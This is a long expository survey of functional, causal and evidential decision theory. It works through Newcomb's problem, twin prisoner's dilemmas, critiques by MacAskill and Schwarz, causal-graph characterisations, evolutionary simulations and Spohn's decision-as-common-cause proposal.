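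Some traits are harder to classify because having the trait may consist partly in how one would decide. Soares and Levinstein discuss a button that kills all psychopaths. An agent would prefer a world without psychopaths, but she would much rather live alongside them than die, and she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. If psychopathy is a condition that merely influences her choice, FDT treats it as fixed. If being a psychopath just means being disposed to acts like pressing the button, then whether she is one depends on her decision function, and she should not press it. Soares and Levinstein find the second reading more natural but accept that the case can be modelled either way.

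*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (William MacAskill, 2019) describes a predictor that uses nationality. Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, so the predictor fills the closed box only for Scots. Suppose that 80 of 100 Scots and 20 of 100 English players take one box. Then 80 of the 100 one-boxers find the closed box full, but only 20 of the 100 two-boxers do. EDT would recommend one box to a player who didn't know her nationality, because her choice would be evidence of it. But if she knows she is Scottish, she knows the closed box is full whatever she does, so CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking both.

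At the bottom of the scale are coincidences, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a pink calculator in Paris and another that happens to be pink in Tokyo. If the Parisian buyer had chosen a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. But an agent rarely knows for certain that a match is a coincidence. The player who had seen ten correct predictions in a row had a credence of about .00102 that the predictor was infallible. If an infallible predictor would have to work by modelling her, then m is .00102, and FDT recommends one box, as EDT does. FDT is therefore at least as sensitive as EDT to small credences in a real link of this kind.

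### Whether FDT gives up the case for one-boxing

MacAskill uses the nationality example to argue that FDT fails by its supporters' own standard. He says one-boxing was appealing because the predictor was reliable, regardless of how it worked. Few realistic predictors would run anything like the agent's algorithm. They might rely on her past behaviour, or paint the transparent box her favourite colour because they know she will struggle to leave it. FDT would therefore recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem.

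Several commenters on MacAskill's critique replied that two-boxing is the right choice when the prediction is based on nationality. That seems correct for a player who knows her own nationality, and EDT also recommends two-boxing in that case. FDT is at a disadvantage when she knows only the predictor's track record and not what the prediction was based on. An evidential decision theorist can rely on the record, but a functional decision theorist has to guess how the predictor works.

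The AI researcher Abram Demski suggested that even a prediction based on nationality might depend somewhat on the player's decision. Perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it shaped how they make this decision. If one of them were to decide differently, the others might too. Suppose the predictor fills the box for Scots if most Scots take one box. If 80% of them do, losing ten percentage points would not change the prediction. But if 55% do, the figure would fall to 45% and the predictor would leave the box empty. On this view, FDT's advice to a Scot could depend on how evenly Scots are divided.

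### Sudden changes in the advice

MacAskill's next objection concerns the boundary between prediction and mere statistical correlation. He imagines a physical process, similar to a lesion, that both makes people take one box and puts money in the closed box. FDT ignores the correlation and recommends taking both boxes. He then adds someone who inspects the lesion and fills the box if the lesion is the kind that produces one-boxing. MacAskill expects functional decision theorists to switch to one-boxing because someone is now making a prediction, and he finds it arbitrary that an intermediary should matter so much. He also imagines making the lesion gradually more complex until it amounts to a predictor, so that at some stage a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's advice.

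One commenter argued that the intermediary makes no difference. If the agent's decision function has no influence on the lesion, it also has no influence on a prediction based on the lesion, so FDT recommends taking both boxes in every case. This argument addresses the intermediary but not the gradual series.

Commenters replied to the series by pointing out that every theory that picks the best option has switching points. A traveller comparing two hotels will change her mind at some point if the price of one gradually rises. This is a good reply if the value of one-boxing also changes gradually. Then, as m rises through .001, the two options are almost equally good, so it hardly matters which one the agent takes. But if each process either computes her function or doesn't, the difference in value will jump, unlike the difference between the hotels. One-boxing would be $1,000 worse than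 two-boxing at one stage and, with a 99% reliable predictor, $979,000 better at the next.

Defenders of FDT therefore need dependence to come in degrees. If an agent is unsure where the boundary lies, her expected values will change smoothly, but this assumes that there is a boundary.

### Which function a physical process computes

MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign machine computes the negative of each sum. If people in the foreign country read a minus sign as positive and its absence as negative, both machines compute the same function and differ only in notation. Nothing inside the machines settles which description is correct. MacAskill concludes that the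 answer depends on how we choose to interpret the predictor, so FDT's advice does too.

A commenter answered that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a simple rule translates the states of one into those of the other, and that FDT needs nothing more. If a simulation of the agent outputs "deux boîtes" whenever she decides on two boxes, she doesn't have to settle whether the two outputs are really the same. She compares the case in which she takes one box and the simulation outputs "une boîte" with the case in which she takes two and it outputs "deux boîtes". The comparison depends on how the predictor responds to each output.

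This answers the calculator example, but MacAskill has a further worry. On most accounts of computation, a physical process computes a function if some mapping links its states to the steps of the calculation, and there are a great many possible mappings. Under one of them, part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function. The agent would then have to suppose that the economy changes with her decision, which is absurd.

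One could require the mapping to be short, in the spirit of algorithmic information theory. A mapping from the economy to her decision function would probably have to list the matches one by one, so the mapping itself would supply all the information about the function. The requirement would have to cover the function's behaviour on many inputs, because a very short rule can pair any event that has two outcomes with a single choice between one box and two. Shortness also comes in degrees, which would help with the sudden changes. But this is only a sketch, and one would still have to choose how short the mapping must be.

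Demski accepts that the problem is serious and that a satisfactory account must not link the agent to the economy. He adds that for other purposes, such as deciding whether an organism is suffering, he also needs facts about which computations are running. Someone who thinks suffering depends on computation cannot hold this objection against FDT alone, though MacAskill could reject that view of suffering as well.

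### Correlations that survive a change of source code

One proposal from the online discussion is meant to avoid the question of which function a predictor computes. In it, a designer chooses an agent's source code before the agent meets the predictor. Under this proposal, the prediction depends on the agent to the extent that the prediction is based on correlations that hold whichever code the designer chooses.

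Suppose 99% of brown-eyed people take one box, 99% of blue-eyed people take both, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. Replacing an agent's two-boxing program with a one-boxing program would not change the prediction, so the correlation would no longer hold. Now suppose the predictor has watched the agent play 100 earlier games and expects her to take one box if she did so in most of them. A different program would have played those games differently, which would have changed the prediction. The proposal therefore counts this dependence, even though the predictor knows nothing about how the agent thinks.

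One critic replied that the original definition already covers the second predictor, because the agent's earlier selves ran the same decision function and their choices caused the prediction. The critic added that an agent who knows how this predictor works can exploit it by taking one box in slightly more than half of her games. The closed box is then always full, and she averages close to $1,000,500. The proposer answered that the definitions may still differ for an agent who changes her strategy between games, since it is less clear what function she has been computing.

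Another difficulty is that people can't choose their source code. Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered a variant of FDT in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They found that she must still suppose that a function gives an output it doesn't give. The predictor has studied the function she actually uses, so for the prediction to match her choice, she must imagine the predictor responding as if that function had behaved like the alternative.

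The proposal works best for predictors who examine the agent. It has trouble with two machines that were built separately and run the same program. If a designer replaces the program in one, the other runs as before and the two no longer match. The correlation survives only if "changing the source code" means changing it in both machines at once, and then we need to know which machines count as running the same code.

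### Decision rules in a causal graph

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes these two meanings precise. A *mechanised* causal graph gives each ordinary variable a second variable, its mechanism, which fixes how the ordinary variable responds to its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, which determines what she will do for each possible observation. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow from her decision rule to the predictor's way of predicting replaces the trait as the explanation of the correlation.

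EDT conditions on the decision and CDT intervenes on it, and both also take into account what the agent has observed. MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as differing from CDT in two ways. It intervenes on the decision rule without conditioning on her observations, which makes it *updateless*, and it uses a graph whose arrows stand for logical as well as physical influence. Since a theory can have either feature without the other, they obtain six theories:

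| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Twin prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both | Stay silent |
| CDT | Both | Both | Confess |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both | Stay silent |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Stay silent |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Confess |
| FDT | One box | One box | Stay silent |

In the middle column, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor puts in the million if it predicts that she will take only that box when she sees the million. If the predictor is 99% reliable, an agent who always takes both boxes averages $11,000, while an agent who takes only the million when she sees it, and both boxes when it is missing, averages $990,010.

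The row for updateless CDT is the most relevant to what a predictor must share with the agent. This theory uses only physical causes, yet it recommends taking one box, because the agent's decision rule existed before the prediction and influenced it. Logical influence makes a difference only with the twins, two programs compiled from the same source code. If intervening on the agent's rule means altering her own compiled program, her twin's stays the same and she should confess. If it means altering how the source code compiles everywhere, her twin's program changes too and she should stay silent. So ordinary causation is enough to connect an agent's decision rule to the prediction when the predictor has examined her, but logical influence is needed to connect it to copies she has never influenced.

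MacAskill attacks the updateless part of FDT with a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill her if she takes it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box because it expected her to take the right one, and it wrote a note saying so. FDT recommends the left box, because if her function's output were "left", the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there. CDT and EDT recommend the right box. MacAskill thinks that when an agent knows for certain the outcome of each option, she should choose the best one.

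Demski replies that anyone disposed to go left saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, and that complaining about the bomb is like complaining about a good bet after losing it. This shows that the disposition is worth having, but MacAskill can grant that, since he thinks the best kind of person to be will sometimes perform an act that is not the best available. An agent who sees the bomb has already lost the bet, and it is hard to see why she should also choose the option that kills her.

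### How an agent could learn the arrows

MacDermott and colleagues also compare what an agent must find out before she can use each theory. To use EDT, she can watch similar agents and record their choices and payoffs. To use CDT, she needs something like a randomized trial that assigns acts to similar agents in a way the predictor could not foresee. For updateless CDT, the trial would assign decision rules instead of acts. To use FDT, she would need to know what happens when the output of a mathematical function changes wherever it occurs, and no trial can bring that about. They conclude that "FDT has an epistemic problem", because nobody can yet say how an agent could discover logical dependences even in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and their formula takes the graph as given.

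Demski points out that CDT also takes a graph as given, and doubts that physical dependences are always easier to learn. A robot playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself might quickly infer that it controls the other player, but could take much longer to discover that the two run on separate computers. Its inference would depend on how it experiments, though. If it varies its moves with a pseudo-random number generator and the simulation has the same seed, the moves will match in every round, but if it uses a physically random device that the simulation lacks, the correlation will disappear. The robot can't learn from either result what would follow if the function they share had a different output.

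MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless EDT as a substitute for FDT. It conditions on the agent's decision rule, so it needs only observed correlations, and it recommends the same choices as FDT in all three columns of the table. They think the two differ only in problems that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion. If so, an agent could get nearly all the benefits of FDT without a theory of logical influence, though she would still need a way to tell which other agents share her rule.

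### Defining a logical intervention

Other researchers have tried to define the missing operation, a logical version of Pearl's do-operator. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that takes any mathematical statement and returns the agent's beliefs supposing that statement is true, but they did not know how to define one.

In a physical graph, an agent never sees the effects of an act before she performs it, so it makes no difference whether an intervention keeps or discards her observations of those effects. In a logical graph it can matter, because she can observe something that depends on a decision she hasn't made yet. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, for example, she sees the million while she is still deliberating. If the intervention keeps that observation, the box is full whichever choice she considers, so she should take both boxes. If it discards and recomputes everything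 that depends on her function, the box would probably be empty if she took both, so she should take only one. FDT recommends taking one, so it needs an intervention that discards the observation.

The operator also needs a graph. One online proposal is to infer the arrows from the pattern of dependence in an agent's beliefs, much as statisticians infer causal graphs from data. But logical correlations disappear once the agent has worked out the answers, so she would have to use an earlier state of her beliefs, such as the prices a logical inductor set while it was still uncertain.

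Alternatively, she could measure how much deriving one result shortens the derivation of another. Someone who has multiplied 678 by 987 needs only one more addition to multiply 678 by 988, so the two results are closely linked. This measure resembles algorithmic mutual information, and it works even for facts she already knows. However, starting from the second result saves about as much work, so the measure doesn't show which way an arrow points, and patterns of independence don't always determine this either. FDT needs the direction because if the arrow ran from the predictor's computation to the agent's function, an intervention on her function would cut it, and she would take both boxes again.

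## Why causal decision theorists refuse to act on logical correlation

FDT is unfinished, but the twin prisoners remain a problem for CDT, one that is hardest when the twins are computer programs. Suppose a deterministic AI system wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of it, run the copy far away, and give both programs identical inputs, including a simulated room with a whiteboard and markers. Each program can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself.

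| | Copy sends | Copy takes |
|---|---|---|
| Send | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem. No signal could reach the copy in time to affect its choice, and taking pays $1,000 more whatever the copy does, so CDT recommends taking. Two programs that follow CDT get $1,000 each, while two that send get $1,000,000 each.

Critics of CDT point out that unless a machine malfunctions, the programs must do the same thing. If one writes a sentence on its whiteboard, the same sentence appears on the other's. A program offered $10,000,000 to make the two boards differ would fail however elaborate its method, because its copy would use the same method. So only two of the four cells in the table can occur, and the program is in effect choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Nobody can reply that a predictor is rewarding irrationality, because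 there is no predictor. The argument also doesn't depend on an earlier commitment, since it applies equally once both programs are running.

The critics also object to how CDT calculates expected value. If the program is 99% confident that the copy will take the $1,000, CDT values sending at $10,000 and taking at $11,000. But the program knows that it will end up with $1,000,000 if it sends, so it should not expect $10,000 from sending.

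All this assumes that a program can be free to choose even though its code and inputs settle what it will do. Philosophers call this view compatibilism, and Ahmed assumes it too, under the name "soft determinism", for his bet on the past in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Suppose the authorities made the copy on Monday and both programs choose on Friday. Afterwards, a program could take a sealed backup of its Monday state, run it on Friday's inputs, and see it make the same choice. The critics conclude that the program has a kind of control over what the untouched backup does.

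### Holding the copy's choice fixed

Causal decision theorists answer that the program cannot influence its copy, so the program should hold the copy's choice fixed when it compares its own options. Schwarz says in *Decision-making under determinism* that raising your arm may be evidence that your twin raised an arm yesterday, but that you have no causal control over what other people did in the past. Nobody can influence the laws of nature or mathematical truths either, including what a piece of code outputs for given inputs.

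Causal decision theorists can accept the correlation but deny that it matters to the choice. Schwarz agrees that prisoners who stay silent in the twins' case do better, since by hypothesis their twins stay silent too, but he still thinks a prisoner should confess.

A causal theorist also has a reply about the two impossible cells. One function can't give two outputs for the same input, but a physical machine can fail to compute the function. We can suppose that the program takes while the copy sends by imagining a tiny fault in one machine, much like Lewis's small miracles. Everyone may be sure that no fault will occur, but imagining one shows that the act itself contributes $1,000. We reason about people this way too. A driver who braked can ask what would have happened if she hadn't, even if the state of her brain made braking certain.

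However, Elga's dilemma showed that in a deterministic world nobody can hold fixed everything they don't influence. Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* and McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* both treat this as a problem for versions of CDT that are based on what would happen if the agent chose differently.

Schwarz thinks only some of the counterexamples based on determinism are serious. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, he says raising the arm looks like the better choice to him in the bet on the past, so he isn't worried that CDT recommends it. The bet on the laws does worry him, because someone who has strong evidence for a theory and wants to tell the truth should surely affirm it. If he is right, an agent's lack of influence over something is not always a good enough reason to hold it fixed. A causal theorist can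 still say that we should change as little as possible, and that a fault in one machine does not change the other.

The rule is harder to defend in a game based on the whiteboards. Suppose the program can leave its board blank and receive $1,000,000, or write either "up" or "down" and receive $10,000,000 if the copy's board shows something different. Under CDT, writing either word is worth $10,000,000 times the probability that the copy doesn't write that word. The copy can't write both words, so at least one of them is worth $5,000,000 or more, and CDT never recommends leaving the board blank. The program and its copy write the same word, and both get nothing.

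Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about the woman whom Death will find in whichever city she chooses. She can pay $1 for a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. Using it to choose her city would give her a 50% chance of surviving, which is worth $500,000 to her. But CDT treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so one of the two cities already seems to offer at least a 50% chance, and she turns the coin down. Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists wouldn't agree that CDT gets such cases wrong. The whiteboard game still seems worse for them than the original choice between sending and taking. Taking is better in the original choice whatever the copy does, but in the whiteboard game CDT advises giving up a sure million for a prize that the program predicts it won't win.

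The impossible cells matter less than they seem to. Suppose faults make the two programs' choices differ once in a thousand runs, so that all four cells occur. Programs that send still average $999,000, and programs that take average $2,000. If the impossibility of the other two cells were the reason to send, this fault rate would remove it. Most critics would still send, so they must be relying on the payoff they expect given each act, as EDT always has. Their intuition is strongest when the copy would match even arbitrary choices. Two slightly different programs might soon diverge on arbitrary choices, even if they reliably made the same choice when real money was at stake.

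### Supposing that a function has a different output

Another objection is to how FDT uses the correlation. To compare two acts, an FDT agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, objected that nobody has a good model of such suppositions.

In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime, and accept everything that follows. If an FDT agent reasoned this way from the supposition that her function outputs "both boxes", anything would follow. She could conclude both that the closed box is empty and that it contains a million dollars, so she could not calculate an expected utility.

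Suppose she somehow stops before reaching a contradiction. She presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, since otherwise she might doubt that 0 = 1 is false. But if her function actually outputs "one box", those axioms entail that it does not output "both boxes", as she is now supposing it does. Her revised beliefs therefore break the rule that anyone certain of some statements must be certain of whatever they entail. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can adapt a theorem by James Joyce that derives expected utility maximization from more basic constraints on preferences and beliefs, but Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

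It is also unclear what else we should change when we make such a supposition. The product of 678 and 987 is 669186, and the product of 678 and 988 is 669864. If we suppose that the first product is 669168, we could leave the second at 669864, but then the two would differ by 696 instead of 678. We could lower the second product to 669846 to keep the difference at 678, but then we would have to decide which further products to change.

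An FDT agent faces the same difficulty with her other decisions. Schwarz asks whether her outputs in other problems stay the same when she supposes a different output in this one. If they don't, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a woman who wants to get fit, which takes a few dozen trips to the gym, but hates exercise. On their account, an FDT agent goes this week because she assumes she will make the same choice in later weeks, as long as nothing relevant changes. But their formula has a separate variable for each set of inputs, so next week's choice changes with this week's only if the graph links them, and the formula doesn't determine when it should.

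Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty of working out what would follow from an impossible statement "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. People are also fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them and at working out how a different decision would have affected the prediction. An FDT agent needs only this narrower ability and does not have to reason about every impossible statement.

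FDT's formula answers part of Schwarz's objection. The agent changes one variable in a graph and recalculates only what lies downstream, so she doesn't derive everything that follows from her supposition. Her probabilities for the variables in the graph also stay coherent, as long as the graph leaves out the arithmetic that settles her function's real output. But FDT has no general method for deciding what to leave out and where the arrows go. The comparison with mathematicians is only partly helpful, since they usually don't know whether the conjecture is false. An FDT agent may be almost certain that she will take one box, and she must still work out what would happen if her function's output were "both".

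Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This is possible, since there could be such agents. It might be enough for a predictor who has examined the agent, because examining a different kind of agent would have led to a different prediction. But it doesn't settle what a separately built copy would do. The agent would also have to suppose that the copy was a different kind of agent, and would need a reason to do so.

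Causal decision theorists cannot simply refuse to consider impossible situations, because some of them already consider such situations. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, blame the trouble with deterministic laws on the standard way of evaluating "if I were to do otherwise". One of their two remedies is to include impossible worlds in that evaluation. Schwarz had suggested something similar. He admits that it has drawbacks, but denies that CDT needs impossible worlds for everyday choices. When we ask what would happen if a woman took one box, we can imagine that she had a decision function that selects one box, which is possible even if her actual function selects both.

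This objection shows that FDT lacks a worked-out account of its central supposition. It is compatible with the correlation being real and with an agent being right to take that correlation into account. EDT doesn't need the supposition, because an agent who hasn't yet decided can ask what to expect given each act.

### Whether FDT agents do better

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on how we measure success. In his example, Stormy is blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion that would ruin him if it came out, and she will keep quiet if he pays her $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and Donald is certain that nothing like this will happen again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this advice insane,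 since Donald is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

Yudkowsky and Soares give figures for a similar case. A blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens to cause damage of $1,000,000. She targets people only if she predicts that they will pay, but she makes this prediction by mistake for 0.09% of those who would refuse. The results for two groups of 10,000 people would be:

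| | Number blackmailed | Average loss in the whole group | Average loss among those blackmailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would refuse | 9 | $900 | $1,000,000 |
| Would pay | 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Refusing looks slightly better if we compare the whole groups, and far worse if we compare only people who have received the threat. FDT compares the whole groups, so it recommends refusing as long as the error rate is below 0.1%. If ruin is also as bad for Donald as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing to pay $1 only if Stormy makes this mistake less than once in a million cases. A commenter objected that FDT would therefore recommend paying many fallible blackmailers. Schwarz agreed, but his example needs only one blackmailer who is reliable enough.

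Schwarz prefers to judge decision theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. By that standard CDT usually does better, because it recommends the best option still available. He concedes that he can't prove this is the right test, and that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT. He accepts the correlation and even its effect on average winnings, and denies only that those averages determine what a person should do now.

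Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor cares only whether people take one box, not how they decide. Schwarz objects that "depends" is ambiguous. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the winnings also depend on what is in the closed box, which the player can't control.

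In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in the original Newcomb's problem, but a demon has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expects the player to take *both* boxes in the original. Everyone takes both boxes in this new game, so people who would take one box in the original leave with $1,000, and people who would take both leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz thinks this game is no less fair than the original, and that we can't say which kind of demon an agent is more likely to meet without knowing more about the world.

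Defenders of FDT can reply that people win the million in the original problem by being disposed to take one box in that very problem, whereas nothing they would do in Newcomb's Revenge wins it for them. But unless we already accept that the contents of the box depend on the player's decision in the relevant sense, this difference doesn't make the original fair, and causal theorists do not accept that. Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they lack a precise definition of fairness. If someone kept a copy of an FDT agent and punished anyone who acted as the copy did, the FDT agent would always lose, even though the punishment would depend only on what people do.

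In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than never have existed. Suppose he values a happy life without children at 100, a miserable life with them at 90, and not existing at 0. If s is the probability that he would not have existed had FDT recommended against children, then not having children is worth 100(1 − s) according to FDT, which therefore recommends having them if s is more than .1. CDT recommends not having them, and a man who follows CDT has the better life.

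Commenters objected that the case makes no sense as a chain of identical choices, since the father would need the same reason to have children, and so would the grandfather. Schwarz answered that he had assumed only that the man has reason to *believe* his father faced the same choice. Another commenter thought the comparison unfair because, for an FDT agent, not having children means not existing. But the man already exists when he chooses, whichever theory he follows. The case is also stranger than blackmail, because the man in Procreation owes his existence to his father's disposition, whereas Donald's own willingness to refuse protects him from Stormy.

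### An evolutionary test

Counting descendants would reverse the verdict in Procreation, since people who never have children leave none. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper 2020) uses such a measure to compare decision theories in computer simulations. Agents play games for points, and those with more points are more likely to be copied into the next generation.

The main simulation begins with 10,000 agents, split equally among three types. Defectors always defect and stand in for CDT agents, cooperators always cooperate, and FDT agents calculate what to do. In each generation, the program pairs agents at random 100 times to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 7 points each and two defectors get 4 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. The program then copies 1% of the agents, favouring high scorers, removes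 1%, favouring low scorers, and gives 0.1% a new type at random.

Before each game, every agent receives a signal of the other agent's type that is right 90% of the time. An FDT agent cooperates if the signal indicates another FDT agent, because another FDT agent that gets the same signal will make the same choice. Otherwise it defects. In the first generation, FDT agents have an expected score of 6.8 points, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1, and FDT agents later take over the population.

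When Topper made the signal right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. FDT agents became dominant only when accuracy reached about 65%. They eventually took over even when CDT agents began with a large majority, but only because agents randomly changing type kept producing more FDT agents. Without those changes, CDT agents stayed ahead by about nine to one.

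Topper's second game is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. FDT agents soon took over when the predictor was right 99% of the time. They quickly became dominant in three of six runs when the prizes and the predictor's accuracy were random, with accuracy always above 50%. In the third game, players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. FDT agents assume that other FDT agents will guess the same number, while CDT agents ignore other CDT agents. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. Topper admits that this model of CDT is "rather shallow", since causal decision theorists can predict one another without thinking they influence one another.

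The simulations show that a disposition to cooperate with similar agents can spread if agents can recognize one another well enough, but not that the disposition has to come from FDT. An agent that blindly followed the rule "cooperate when the signal indicates your own type" would do just as well in the prisoner's dilemma. EDT agents could too, but Topper left them out, citing EDT's problems and unpopularity. A causal theorist can accept all these results, because they measure how well types of agent do on average, and Schwarz had already granted that selfish FDT agents might do better by that measure.

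### Caring about the other person

Schwarz thinks there is a better way to design agents who cooperate and resist blackmail, which is to change what they want. If Donald were proud enough to prefer ruining both himself and Stormy to giving in, CDT would tell him to refuse, and a blackmailer who knew this would leave him alone. A prisoner who cares about her copy's sentence as much as her own will want to minimize the total number of years they serve:

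| | Copy confesses | Copy stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | 10 years in total | 10 years in total |
| Stay silent | 10 years in total | 2 years in total |

Silence is now at least as good as the alternative whatever the copy does, so CDT permits it. If there is any chance that the copy will stay silent, CDT recommends it. The software twins need to care far less about each other. Sending costs a program $1,000 and gives its copy $1,000,000, so CDT recommends sending if the program cares more than a thousandth as much about the copy's money as about its own.

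This proposal makes the correlation unnecessary for cooperation without denying it, and may describe human behaviour better than FDT. A commenter on Schwarz's discussion of Newcomb's Revenge argued that problems like Newcomb's are common, since people constantly judge others' character to decide whether to trust them. Schwarz replied that this may be true if people care only about things like money or prison years, but real people also care about one another, their integrity and their reputation.

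But moderate concern for others is not always enough. If the prisoner counts her copy's years as half as important as her own, silence is better only if she is more than about 42% confident that the copy will stay silent. Two such prisoners could reasonably both stay silent or both confess, depending on what each expects of the other. The proposal also leaves open what a selfish agent should do, which was the original question. Another commenter complained that changing an agent's desires to repair its choices blurs the distinction between goals and strategies. That criticism seems fair if the aim is to find the correct theory of choice, but less so if it is to build an agent that does well.

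A case from the comments on Schwarz's critique is more troubling, because everyone in it already wants the same thing. A commenter posed it as a puzzle about autopilots, and Schwarz adapted it to three human pilots whose plane follows their majority vote. They all reason from the same data. There is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have affected one of them, changing that pilot's vote. If so, the plane should divert to the nearest airport, and otherwise it should continue.

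A pilot's vote makes a difference only if the other two disagree, and they will disagree only if something has gone wrong with one of them. In that situation it is best to divert. So CDT seems to recommend that each pilot vote to divert, which means a healthy crew would never reach its destination. EDT recommends voting to continue, because each pilot can expect the others to vote the same way. Caring more about one another would not help the pilots, since they already have the same aims. Schwarz calls the result "at first glance, perplexing" and notes that the case would be relatively easy to set up.

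He had suggested a better voting system for the autopilots, in which each would decide as if the others were not there and the plane would continue only if all three agreed. An engineer could adopt that rule, but autopilots already flying under majority rule would still have to decide how to vote.

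## Ways to take logical correlation into account within causal decision theory

Schwarz's proposals change what agents want or how a plane counts their votes. Other writers have looked for a causal reason to take one box or cooperate with a copy that doesn't require changing the agents' desires or the rules of the game.

### The player might be the simulation

Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by running a detailed simulation of the player that thinks and chooses just as she does. The simulated player must not be able to tell that she is simulated. If a sign in her room said "simulation", she could take one box while the real player took both, and the forecast would be wrong. So a player who knows how this predictor works can't be sure whether she is the real player or the simulated one. Suppose her credence in each possibility is ½.

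Her choice now has an effect that she would otherwise have overlooked. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the original's closed box. If she is the original, taking one box costs $1,000. Suppose that in either case she cares only about how much money the original ends up with. The causal advantage of taking one box is then

.5 × $1,000,000 − .5 × $1,000 = $499,500

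CDT therefore recommends taking only one box. It would do so whenever the agent's credence in being the simulation is above about 0.1%, or above about 4.8% with the stakes of the small problem.

This is still a strictly causal theory. The player holds fixed everything she doesn't influence, including what the other version of her does, and logical correlation plays no part in the calculation. For the same reason, the argument covers few cases.

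The argument fails for a selfish player. The predictor will presumably shut the simulation down as soon as it has chosen, so a simulation that cares only about itself gains nothing either way. The player's choice then matters to her only if she is the original, so two-boxing comes out $500 better. For the argument to work, the simulation has to care at least a thousandth as much about the original's money as the original does, the same degree of concern that the software twins needed to send. The argument therefore relies partly on Schwarz's remedy of changing what agents want.

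The software twins themselves are selfish, and being unsure which twin they are gives them no causal reason not to take, because either twin still gets more by taking. Critics of CDT add that the twins could know which one they are. One might wear a blue hat and the other a red one, or the authorities might have altered the copy's goals, and the two could still reason so similarly that their choices nearly always matched.

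Many predictors run no simulation. They might instead rely on the player's genes or on records of people like her, and a player can be sure that she isn't an entry in someone's records. The critics also doubt that worries about being a simulation explain why one-boxing appeals to people. They imagine a player who practises with play money as often as she likes. The closed box is full whenever she takes only that box and empty whenever she takes both, even when she changes her mind at the last moment. When she then plays for real money, she will feel that she knows what each choice leads to, whether or not the predictor uses simulations. Causal decision theorists can consistently answer that this feeling is mistaken and that one-boxing is right only when a simulation might be doing the choosing, but they then give no weight to the match itself between choices and predictions.

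### Making the decision a common cause

Wolfgang Spohn had been a two-boxer since 1976, but he came to find two-boxers' usual excuse for ending up with less money "self-pitying". In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. His argument starts from a puzzle other than Newcomb's problem.

In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a scientist offers a woman $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. The payment doesn't depend on whether she drinks it. By noon the scan is over, so drinking would only make her ill. If she can foresee this, it is hard to see how she could intend to drink.

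According to Spohn, the usual causal graph of this case lacks a variable for the decision, which he separates from the act of drinking. By "decision" he means the whole state of belief and desire that ends in an intention. If the woman makes up her mind before midnight, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. When she decides, her options are $10,000 with a few hours of illness, or neither, so CDT recommends deciding to drink. At noon she drinks without deliberating again, because Spohn counts refusing to reconsider as part of having decided.

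Eells had already put a decision variable into Newcomb's problem, but with different arrows:

- **Eells:** a hidden trait influences the prediction and the decision, and the decision causes the act.
- **Spohn:** the decision influences the prediction and also causes the act.

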